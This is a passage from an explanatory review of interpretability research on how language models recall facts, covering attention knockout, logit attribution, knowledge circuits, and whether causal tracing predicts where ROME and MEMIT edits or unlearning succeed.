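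The experiment shows that the search would return a handful of neurons whether or not the MLP module contains facts. Finding grammar in the module does not rule out facts, since it could hold both. The result for "scattered" is more troubling, because a neuron that seemed to follow a rule turned out to follow word frequencies. A supposed Dublin neuron could likewise respond to any text about Ireland that calls for a city. Still, Niu and colleagues use a demanding test for knowledge, because they expect it to carry over to synonyms and reversed statements. A model could fail that test and still hold an association between Ireland and Dublin that it learned from text about Ireland.

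### Three steps from subject to answer

Knowledge neurons show which memories affect an answer, but not how the answer gets from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed that path in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

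The researchers' main tool is attention knockout. Attention assigns each token a weight before combining information from them. Knockout sets the score behind one of these weights to minus infinity, so the weight becomes zero and one token can no longer draw on another at that layer. The rest of the model runs normally. Unlike causal tracing, knockout starts from an intact run and measures how much the answer's probability falls. Information could still pass between the two tokens at other layers, so the researchers blocked the connection across nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

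Blocking the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut that probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking the relation had its effect at earlier layers than blocking the subject, so the final token seems to receive information about the relation first. From these and further experiments, Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps.

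The model first adds information about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. To see what a hidden state contains, the researchers converted it into word probabilities as if it were the output of the last layer. For "Iron Man", the state at the last subject token gave high probabilities to words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 most probable words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while setting attention outputs to zero reduced it by less than 30%.

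Not all of these associated words correspond to facts. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure counts any uncommon word from a passage that mentions the subject, so it does not distinguish facts from other associations.

Next, the relation reaches the final token. In the last step, attribute extraction, attention at the final token uses the relation to pick out one attribute of the enriched subject. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's final answer was the top-ranked word in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's state favored, so attention does more than copy the top word. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since giving attention an early,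 unenriched version of the subject reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

Some of the factual association seems to lie in the attention weights. In 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose weights alone connected one of the subject's tokens with the answer. The balance between MLP modules and attention may vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports that early MLP modules matter most in GPT-style models, but that attention holds more of the factual association in models based on Qwen. Searching only MLP modules may therefore miss part of what a model has stored about a subject.

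### Adding up the candidates

The word that attention extracts must still score higher than every other word in the vocabulary to become the model's top prediction. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how this happens, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

The researchers used direct logit attribution, which relies on the final hidden state being a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and MLP modules. The step from that state to the logits is nearly linear, so they could convert each contribution separately and measure how much it raised or lowered each word's logit. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could also separate the part that came from the subject from the part that came from the relation.

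For each prompt, they consider two sets of words. The set $S$ contains attributes of the subject under any relation, so for the Colosseum it includes "Italy" and "Rome". The set $R$ contains possible answers to the question for any subject, in this case the names of countries. Only the right answer has to be in both. They found four kinds of component that raise words in these sets at the final token:

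- Subject heads attend to the subject and raise words in $S$.
- Relation heads attend to the relation and raise many words in $R$, in much the same way for every subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both, and usually favor the right answer.
- MLP modules raise many words in $R$ without favoring the right one.

The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between these types of head are somewhat arbitrary. A head counts as a subject head for a relation if, on average, it draws more than ten times as much support for the right answer from the subject as from the relation. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and the heads in between are mixed.

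Invented logits for the Colosseum prompt show how the right answer can win without leading in most of the parts:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| MLP modules | 1.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The subject heads alone would produce "Rome", and the relation heads or the MLP modules alone would produce "Spain". "Italy" has the highest total because every part adds to its logit. To turn the totals into probabilities, the model raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. If these were the only four words, the probabilities would be 87% for "Italy", 7% for "Spain", 4% for "Egypt" and 2% for "Rome", so a lead of a few logits is enough to give one word a high probability.

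The model's outputs show traces of this process. For the Colosseum prompt, it ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Across the whole dataset, excluding components that lowered the answer's logit, 18% of that logit came from subject heads, 24% from relation heads, 27% from mixed heads and 30% from MLP modules.

Subject heads also raise their usual attributes when the prompt calls for a different one. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised "basketball" significantly. Chughtai and colleagues say that such heads "misfire". They found a few subject heads that attended more to the subject when the prompt called for the heads' usual attributes, but all of these heads concerned countries.

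The researchers tested whether each part matters by cutting its direct connection to the output. They left its indirect effects in place so that backup components would not compensate for the cut. The table shows how much the model's average loss (the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability) rose for four of the relations.

| Relation in the prompt | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP modules |
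|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is a professor at the university of | 128% | 503% | 79% | 714% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Every part contributes, but the proportions vary greatly. For sports, subject heads hardly matter, and the information about the player must come mostly through the mixed heads. These figures all measure how the answer is delivered. Direct logit attribution suits only components that act directly on the output, as Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) argue in *InversionView*. The early MLP modules that enrich the subject act through later attention heads, so the method doesn't count their contribution, even if they hold most of what the model has learned about the Colosseum.

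### Recall of the fact, or a shortcut

A model might answer "Seattle" because Seattle is associated with the Space Needle and is a city. It is unclear whether this counts as recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

There is a good case that the answer rests on a stored fact. Nothing in the name "Space Needle" suggests Seattle, so the link must come from training text about that building. The relation heads and MLP modules only make sure the answer is a city, which any method of recall would have to do. Adding up partial evidence can also give exact answers. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds one point if the number is divisible by 2, adds another if it is divisible by 3, and subtracts 1.5. The total is positive for exactly the multiples of 6, though no part of the network stores them.

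But that sum works because any number divisible by both 2 and 3 must be divisible by 6, and no such rule holds for facts. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and died in Princeton, and texts about him mention both cities. A model that had learned only "things that go with Einstein" and "names of cities" would have no basis for distinguishing "was born in the city of" from "died in the city of". It might answer both with whichever city appears more often with his name. On this view, the method looks like recall only because most subjects have one prominent attribute of each type. The model may have stored a link between Einstein and Princeton without storing how they are related.

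Such a link would be more than a cue from the sound of a name, since it is specific to Einstein, but it would lack the relation that the fact tuple includes. A useful test is to ask about one subject under two relations that call for the same type of answer. If the model answers both questions correctly for many subjects, its weights must contain more than links and types. If its wrong answers are consistently the more prominent of the two, it is probably taking the shortcut. An experimenter could also check whether the heads that read from "Einstein" raise "Ulm" under one question and "Princeton" under the other. The ten relations that Chughtai and colleagues used do not allow this test, because no subject has two questions with the same type of answer.

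One of their results suggests that larger models combine the subject and the relation more closely. In Pythia-6.9b, a relation head raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, though it attended only to the words for the relation. When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the name, the head raised the scores of the same sports for every player. In normal runs, then, information about the player evidently reaches the relation words before the head attends to them.

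Other evidence fits the shortcut better. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a model's components together, treating the model as a graph in which attention heads and MLP modules pass information to one another. They removed each connection in turn and restored it only if its removal made the right answer less likely by more than a set amount. The remaining connections formed a circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with less than 10% of the connections kept more than 70% of the original performance, measured by whether the right answer was among the ten most probable words. Random circuits of the same size scored zero.

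The circuit for "The official language of France is French" resembles the account of Chughtai and colleagues. One attention head attends to the relation and produces words such as "language". Another head in the same layer attends to "France" and produces an output that already contains "French". An MLP module three layers later combines the two outputs, and "French" becomes the most probable word.

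The circuits also explain some errors. For "The official currency of Malaysia is called", GPT-2 Medium built up support for both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" in its first layers. An attention head then selected "Malaysian", which relates to the subject but is not a currency. Yao and colleagues also tested two-step questions, such as naming the official currency of a fashion designer's home country. When they removed the text for the first step, the model still gave the final answer. The remaining words no longer formed a sensible question, but they still contained a subject and a type of answer.

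Finding a circuit does not by itself show whether the association it carries is a fact or a bias, because the search can isolate a route from a name to a likely birthplace as readily as one from a landmark to its country. The dataset that Yao and colleagues used classes the relation between names and birthplaces as a bias, not a fact. The method found a circuit with 276 connections for this relation and one with 278 for the countries of landmarks. On new examples, the name circuit ranked the expected birthplace among its top ten words 57% of the time, compared with 7% for the full model.

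### Facts that change with the date

Facts that change over time allow a test similar to the one with Einstein's two cities. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. Both teams are associated with Ronaldo and both are the right type of answer, so a model cannot choose between them on those two properties alone.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept only subjects and relations for which a model gave correct, different answers for at least two different years. Most of the experiments compared two prompts that differed only in the year.

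Attention knockout revealed two routes by which the year affects the answer. Information about the year moves into the subject's tokens in the early to middle layers, and the final token attends directly to the year from the middle layers onward.

To test how the year changes the model's representation of the subject, the researchers copied the hidden state at the last subject token from one year's run into the other's. This raised the answer for the copied year, lowered the answer for the original year, and left the subject's answers for other years almost unchanged. They also checked whether the copied state carried "2010" in a form that would work for any subject. A general year signal estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the subject.

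The relation then influences which attention heads read from the subject. The researchers chose the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when they replaced the relation, compared with when they replaced the year. Removing what these heads took from the last subject token changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads, matched for size. This result is hard to reconcile with an account in which the heads raise the same attributes whatever the question, and looks more like the extraction step that Geva, Bastings and colleagues described. The difference from Pythia-2.8b may come from the larger models or from the prompts, which each included five completed examples.

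On the direct route, MLP modules at the final token produce most of the effect on the answer. When the researchers transferred only the attention signal from one year to the other, the transfer restored 37% to 49% of the difference between the two answers' logits. When they also held those MLP modules at their original outputs, it restored 1% or less.

Recall still involves adding up contributions. In three of the models, the separate effects of the two routes summed to within 5% of their joint effect, and in the fourth the sum was 7% below it. Each route's share depended on the relation. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the effect for political and other positions held, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

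Niwa and colleagues conclude that recall involves selecting among competing facts rather than retrieving a fixed one. Their results rule out a lookup that uses only the subject's name and always returns the same attributes, but they are compatible with one that uses more of the prompt. An MLP module whose keys match both "Ronaldo" and "2010" would still work like a memory. The year came before the name in every prompt. If it came after, the route through the subject would not be available.

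Recall explains these cases better than a shortcut does. The models gave different answers of the same type for the same person, and the hidden state that helped them do so was mostly specific to that person. But the researchers selected cases in which the models succeeded, so the study does not show how often a model can choose between such answers. Many common test questions also have only one prominent answer of the right type, so a correct answer alone does not show whether the model stored the relation or only the link.

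## Whether tracing predicts where a fact can be edited

Causal tracing doesn't change a model's weights, so editing the weights seemed to offer a check on its results. If the middle MLP modules supply "Seattle" when the prompt mentions the Space Needle, a researcher should be able to make the model answer "Paris" by rewriting one of those modules. The new answer should hold when the prompt is rephrased, and the model's answers about other Seattle landmarks should not change. Meng and colleagues argued that an edit with both properties would demonstrate a detailed understanding of how the model stores the association.

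Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at the suspected location does not show that an edit elsewhere would have failed. A proper test has to compare edits at many locations, and do so separately for each fact, because tracing points to different layers for different facts.

### Rank-one model editing

Rank-one model editing (ROME), developed by Meng and colleagues, changes only the second matrix of a single MLP module. It treats this matrix, $W$, as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. Geva, Schuster and colleagues had matched one key and one value to each neuron, but in ROME a key is the whole pattern of activity across the module's neurons, and the values are stored together in $W$. If the columns of $K$ are the keys for everything the module has learned and the columns of $V$ are the matching values, then training has produced a $W$ for which $WK \approx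 V$.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers first compute the key for "Space Needle", $k_*$. They run the model on the name 50 times, each time after a different short random text, and average the inputs to $W$ at the last subject token.

They then use gradient descent to find a value vector, $v_*$, that makes the new answer, "Paris", probable when it replaces the module's output at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Needle as the same kind of thing.

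The last step is to write the pair into the matrix with as little disturbance as possible. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should minimize

$$\|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

and this constrained least-squares problem has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The vector $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the value the researchers want and the one the weight matrix currently returns. The matrix $C = KK^T$ describes which directions the existing keys occupy, and dividing by it weakens the change in directions that many keys share. The keys a model learned in training are unknown, so the researchers estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

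An example with small invented numbers shows what the update does to other subjects. Let each value have two entries, the first raising "Seattle" and the second raising "Paris", and let $C$ be the identity matrix. Suppose $W$ has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 0), and the Space Needle's key is (1, 2). $W$ returns (5, 0) for this key, but the researchers want (0, 5). The formula adds (−1, −2) to the first row and (1, 2) to the second. Both additions are multiples of the key, so the update has rank one.

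| Seattle landmark | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 2) | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| One with an unrelated key | (2, −1) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| One with a similar key | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (1, 3) |

After the edit, the model still places the landmark with an unrelated key in Seattle, but it places the one with a similar key in Paris too. CounterFact's prompts about similar subjects test for such side effects.

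ROME did well on these tests. Meng and colleagues used it to edit GPT-2 XL with 7,500 CounterFact records, one fact at a time. After the edit, the false object was more probable than the true one in 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the rephrased ones. For similar subjects, the true object was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. When they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. Editing through knowledge neurons hardly worked. The false object was more probable in 28.7% of the original prompts, up from 22.2% without any edit.

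The researchers then repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and they carried over best to rephrased prompts when made in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Since tracing had highlighted the same region, the researchers concluded that tracing had located the stored associations.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, spreads each change over MLP modules that they chose by tracing (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of success, rephrasing and specificity, while ROME, applied to one fact at a time, scored 50.3.

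### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

On average across facts, tracing effects are large in the middle layers and edits there work well. This agreement could hold even if a fact's own trace didn't predict where to edit that fact.

Hase and colleagues tested this with the 652 CounterFact facts that they had traced in GPT-J. They edited each fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time, and measured success with a rewrite score:

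$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

The score is the increase in the false object's probability after the edit, divided by the largest increase possible. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. For each fact and layer, the paper compared this score with the fraction of the lost probability that tracing recovered at that layer, restoring five neighboring MLP layers at a time.

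If tracing finds the layers that hold a fact, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

They also fitted regressions to all the edits together to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to a prediction of the rewrite score.

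The result held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset of ordinary questions, and with only the tracing effect at the last subject token. It also held when the researchers replaced tracing with a test of necessity, setting MLP outputs at the subject to zero in a normal run.

Inserting a falsehood may have been the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, because tracing raises the probability of the true answer in a prompt with a noisy subject, while ROME raises the probability of a false answer in a normal prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, some closer to tracing. The table illustrates them with the Autonomous University of Madrid, for which the original task changes the model's answer to Sweden. The percentages are the share of variation in rewrite scores explained by the layer alone, and by the layer and the tracing effect together.

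| Task | Goal of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning of five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | Raise "Sweden" | 94.7%, 94.8% | 77.5%, 77.7% |
| Tracing Reversal | Raise the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 29.4%, 31.0% | 75.1%, 75.2% |
| Fact Erasure | Lower "Spain" | 85.7%, 85.8% | 69.8%, 70.0% |
| Fact Amplification | Raise "Spain" | 88.0%, 88.0% | 42.4%, 43.6% |
| Fact Forcing | Raise "Spain" although noise hides the subject | 42.2%, 42.5% | 63.4%, 66.6% |

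Fact Forcing is a partial exception. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect added about 3 percentage points, and tracing and editing were positively related at many layers. The researchers attribute this to the noisy input, because Fact Amplification has the same goal without the noise and showed a smaller gain. But Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even there, always editing an early or middle layer would work better than using the traces to choose one. The result for Fact Erasure is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored would seem most useful for removing it.

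### How much is a ceiling effect

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is almost no variation for tracing to predict. A near-zero correlation at layer 13, for example, would therefore reveal little about whether that layer holds the fact.

The same problem affects the figure of 94.7%. If average scores at all but one of the layers lie between 96% and 100%, the differences among those layers are tiny, so the layer must predict success so well mainly because edits at the last layer fail. Another result in the study fits this explanation. A regression that used only the tracing effect had a typical error of 0.315, almost exactly the standard deviation the scores would have if one in nine were 0 and the rest were 1 (0.314).

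The ceiling is only part of the explanation, because tracing also added little where scores varied more. ROME's success on rephrased prompts varied much more, and the layer alone explained 27.9% of that variation. Adding the tracing effect raised the figure to only 30.3%. Several of the altered tasks also left plenty of variation unexplained, but across all of them and four editing methods, the tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation in rewrite scores. On a score that averaged success, rephrasing and specificity, facts with larger tracing effects did somewhat worse at most layers, the opposite of what we would expect if tracing showed where to edit.

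Because the edit would have worked at almost any layer, ROME's near-perfect success at layer 6 is not strong evidence that tracing identified the right layer.

The relationship could also be weaker because tracing results can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three wordings was used. For the Space Needle, rewording the prompt moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but they make it hard to say that a model keeps a fact at one particular layer. Differences in wording do not explain the main result of Hase and colleagues, who traced and edited each fact with the same prompt.

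Later comparisons suggest that traces help somewhat in choosing a region of the network, but little in choosing a layer for a particular fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried an improved version of ROME at every layer for every fact, and compared each fact's best layer with the single layer that worked best across the whole dataset. For CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, editing at that single layer succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 100% when each fact was edited at its own best layer. On a harder dataset of biographies, the figures were 82.6% and 89.0%. Good layers were largely the same across datasets but differed between models.

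Choosing a fixed layer by tracing gave 68.9% on the biographies, while a method based on gradients gave 74.8%. The gradient method favors layers where the weight changes that would affect the old answer line up with those that would affect the new one. Datta and colleagues found that tracing did worse than this method in most comparisons but better than picking layers at random.

Even the agreement between averages depends on the model. Park and Jo compared tracing with editing across the layers of their two diffusion models. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working far beyond the layers with large tracing effects. In both models, tracing agreed closely with gradient-based attribution, as it had with zeroing MLP outputs, so an error peculiar to tracing is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream.

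### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing experiments measure different things. Tracing shows which hidden states carry information about the answer during a run, while editing experiments show where changing the weights best alters the answer. The best place to edit a fact can therefore differ from the place that tracing identifies.

ROME's design supports this explanation. ROME finds a vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris", then changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key returns that vector. No step locates the old fact. The old value, $Wk_*$, enters the formula only because the update has to cancel it, whether or not it contains "Seattle". An edit at some layer can succeed as long as the later layers can still use what it adds. This also fits the failure at the last layer, where an edit at the subject's last token comes too late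 for attention to carry anything to the end of the prompt.

ROME can succeed even when there may be no old fact to replace. Meng and colleagues also tested it on 10,000 question-answering records. GPT-2 XL gave the target answer to 22.2% of them before editing and 99.8% afterwards. The model may have already stored some of the answers it didn't give, but it is unlikely to have stored nearly all of them. So a successful edit shows that the model can store a fact at that location, but doesn't show that it already stored one there.

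This explanation is probably right, but it doesn't account for why the answers to the two questions should be unrelated. One might expect the places where a model carries a fact to be a reasonable guide to where an edit would work. Fact Forcing also limits how much the explanation can cover. Hase and colleagues gave that task the same noisy input and the same goal as tracing, and the tracing effect still added only about 3 points.

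### Overriding what other layers hold

They also suggest that an edit can override information in other layers. The layers' outputs are added together, so a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh the rest. If the middle layers together favor "Seattle" by 6 points and an edited module favors "Paris" by 15, "Paris" comes out ahead. In GPT-J, a single ROME edit appeared able to override information built up over five or ten layers, even when the edit was outside that range. Hase and colleagues write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

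This is close to an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. They based it partly on a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, which they cite as finding that reordering a transformer's layers makes little difference. Hase and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues for nearly the opposite point, that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. They count this against their own suggestion, because if later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, it should matter where a fact enters. Hase and colleagues left the question open.

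An override should leave the old fact in place, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to associate certain athletes with the wrong sport. In some runs, they trained only the components that causal tracing had ranked highest. They then trained probes on unedited athletes and applied them to the hidden states for the edited ones. In the early layers, the probes still recovered the original sport with a peak accuracy of almost 100%.

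The later layers of these models still received the original sport but had evidently learned to replace it with another. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, which can change many components at once, so it doesn't prove that a ROME edit works the same way. A probe can also find information that a model no longer uses. But the result is what one would expect if an edit can produce a new answer without changing the source of the old one.

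### Facts spread over many layers

If many layers share in holding a fact, almost any edit will change part of it, and the size of the tracing effect at one layer will matter little. Hase and colleagues tested this idea on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing should be most useful for these facts, because edits at most other layers would miss them. But the choice of edit layer alone explained 92.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 92.9%. The ceiling limits this test as well. If an edit can override a concentrated fact from a layer that doesn't hold it, the edit will succeed wherever the fact is stored.

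*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They studied which layers have to process a name before the model can answer a question about it, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

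To find where the path ends, they first copy the hidden states for "Angela Merkel" at one layer into all the layers above, so that the model does no further processing of the name. The path ends at the earliest layer from which they can do this and still get the answer "German".

They then look for layers below this point that the model doesn't need. They pass the state for the name directly from one layer to a later one, and fill the layers in between with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers were not needed. At each step, they skip as many layers as they can. To find an alternative path, they repeat the search without requiring it to end at the original stopping point.

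| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average length of the main path, counting the initial token vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer at which the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

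A typical fact thus needs several layers, which are often not next to one another, and most facts have at least one other set of layers that can produce the right answer. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could also join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. The state at the end of the main path doesn't always contain everything the model needs. When the researchers kept only that state and filled all the earlier layers with states for the other name, Llama lost the right answer in 44.5% of cases, because layers along the path had also been sending information to later words.

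Hochman and colleagues propose that this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. An edit works if it changes a step the computation depends on, and that step need not be where the model stores the fact. They did not edit any facts, so the proposal remains untested.

They also note that the alternative paths appeared only under intervention. In normal runs, the model may never use the deeper layers for this purpose, and the extra paths could be useless leftovers from training. The depth of these paths also depended on the method. When they stopped filling the skipped layers with states for another name, the average end of Llama's alternative paths moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73. The search probably missed some paths, though, because it was greedy and followed only two routes.

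Redundant computation also doesn't require redundant storage. The study counts any two non-identical paths as different, so they may share layers, and a shared layer could hold the only copy of the fact. Some layers on a path may supply the fact, while others may only put the state for the name into a form that later layers can use. The results make it unlikely that one layer does everything needed to recall a fact, but they don't show how many layers hold a copy of it.

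### Edits at random locations

If edits can succeed in many places, a successful edit is weak evidence about any of them. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed how misleading such evidence can be. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Earlier work had used probes to find the 16 heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful.

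At first, the 16 heads seemed special. When Wang and Veitch added vectors to 16 random heads instead, the effect on truthfulness was much weaker, and often they could see none. At this stage the edit appeared successful, supported by a control condition and a very small p-value.

But a fixed vector may be a poor edit, and especially poor at the random heads, because the researchers calculated the vectors from the same activity they had used to choose the original 16. They therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training the model to prefer true answers over false ones while allowing changes only at those heads. The best edit at the original 16 heads worked about as well as training without that restriction, but the best edit at a random set of 16 often worked just as well.

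They then tried 24 heads one at a time. Five were each as effective as the unrestricted training, and probes had singled out none of these five. Truthfulness cannot be stored solely in one head if five different heads work equally well, so even a perfect edit to a single head does not show that the behavior is stored there.

The comparison with facts is imperfect because truthfulness is a general tendency that affects many answers, whereas a birthplace concerns one person, and because these edits changed attention heads rather than MLP modules. The model may also have many ways to become more truthful, such as becoming more cautious, that have no counterpart in editing the location of the Space Needle. Even so, when edits work better in the middle layers, this may be because the editing method suits those layers, and a better method might remove the difference.

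### When the location does matter

The studies so far mostly judge an edit by whether the model gives the new answer. Guo and colleagues used stricter tests and found that the location of the edit made a large difference. They compared editing the components that tracing ranked highest with editing the MLP layers that look up a fact about the subject. For athletes, they found these layers by training probes on the hidden states and looking for where a player's sport became much easier to decode. For CounterFact, they looked for the MLP modules that contribute most to the answer through the components that later extract it. In each case, they fine-tuned only the chosen components.

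Both kinds of edit could change the answer to the original prompt. But when the researchers asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful extent. The model chose the new sport more often after these edits than after edits at any other location, by over 40 percentage points.

The researchers also tested whether the models could recover the facts they had supposedly lost. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. Since one athlete's sport does not reveal another's, a model that had really lost the facts should not have improved much. The models recovered up to 63% of the facts after edits to components chosen by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

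These results count against using tracing scores to choose what to edit, and Guo and colleagues found that several methods of this kind did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They think such methods favor the components that turn a fact into an answer, because these affect the output most directly, and miss the components that supply the fact. But the results also support part of the original hypothesis, because the lookup layers are MLP layers that add information about a subject to its hidden state. Meng and colleagues had proposed this role for the middle MLP modules based on average traces.

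The relearning test was informative only for the athlete facts, because on the other tasks the models relearned either too easily or hardly at all, whichever components the researchers had edited. The athlete facts are also unusually simple, because there are only three possible sports.

In most models, nobody knows where a fact is actually stored, so a method's results can't be checked against the true location. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing in advance where the facts would be stored. They divided the profiles of 1,200 invented people into six groups and used them to train models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Text about each group could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. Ordinary text could change all the weights.

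The researchers then tried to make the models forget some of these people. Existing methods for removing information often seemed to work, judging by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the information back. A simple gradient-based method that changed only the right weights removed the information much more thoroughly, but it relied on the researchers specifying those weights, which no one can do for an ordinary model.

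The training forced these facts into separate sets of weights, and ordinary training may mix facts together far more. Still, the experiment shows that location can matter a great deal for removing a fact even if it matters little for replacing an answer. The location also need not be a layer, since the weights for one group of facts were scattered through most of the network. A method that ranks whole layers could not have found them.

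This may help explain the negative result for Fact Erasure. Hase and colleagues measured erasure by how far the fact's probability fell. An edit can lower that probability by blocking the answer on its way to the output, whereas relearning and attacks test whether the information is still in the weights. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of making image-and-text models forget particular people, draws a similar distinction between components that are causally involved in an answer and weights that can be edited to change what the model stores. It combines tracing with experiments that transplant weights between models, and reports that the MLP layers it identified were important for removing one person without affecting others.

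### What the mismatch refutes

The mismatch undermines the claim that a model stores a fact only in the layer with the largest tracing effect, by removing the support that successful edits seemed to give it. It does not disprove the claim, because an edit at another layer could override a fact stored in only one place. The evidence against a single location comes from the separate finding that recall usually needs several layers and can often use different ones.

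The mismatch between tracing and editing does not refute the claim that an answer depends on something in the weights. The weights still have to supply "Seattle", whether from one layer or from ten, and if several layers store the fact, erasing one copy leaves the others. The mismatch also does not cast doubt on the experiments in which freezing or zeroing MLP outputs made the right answer less likely, because those experiments did not rely on editing.

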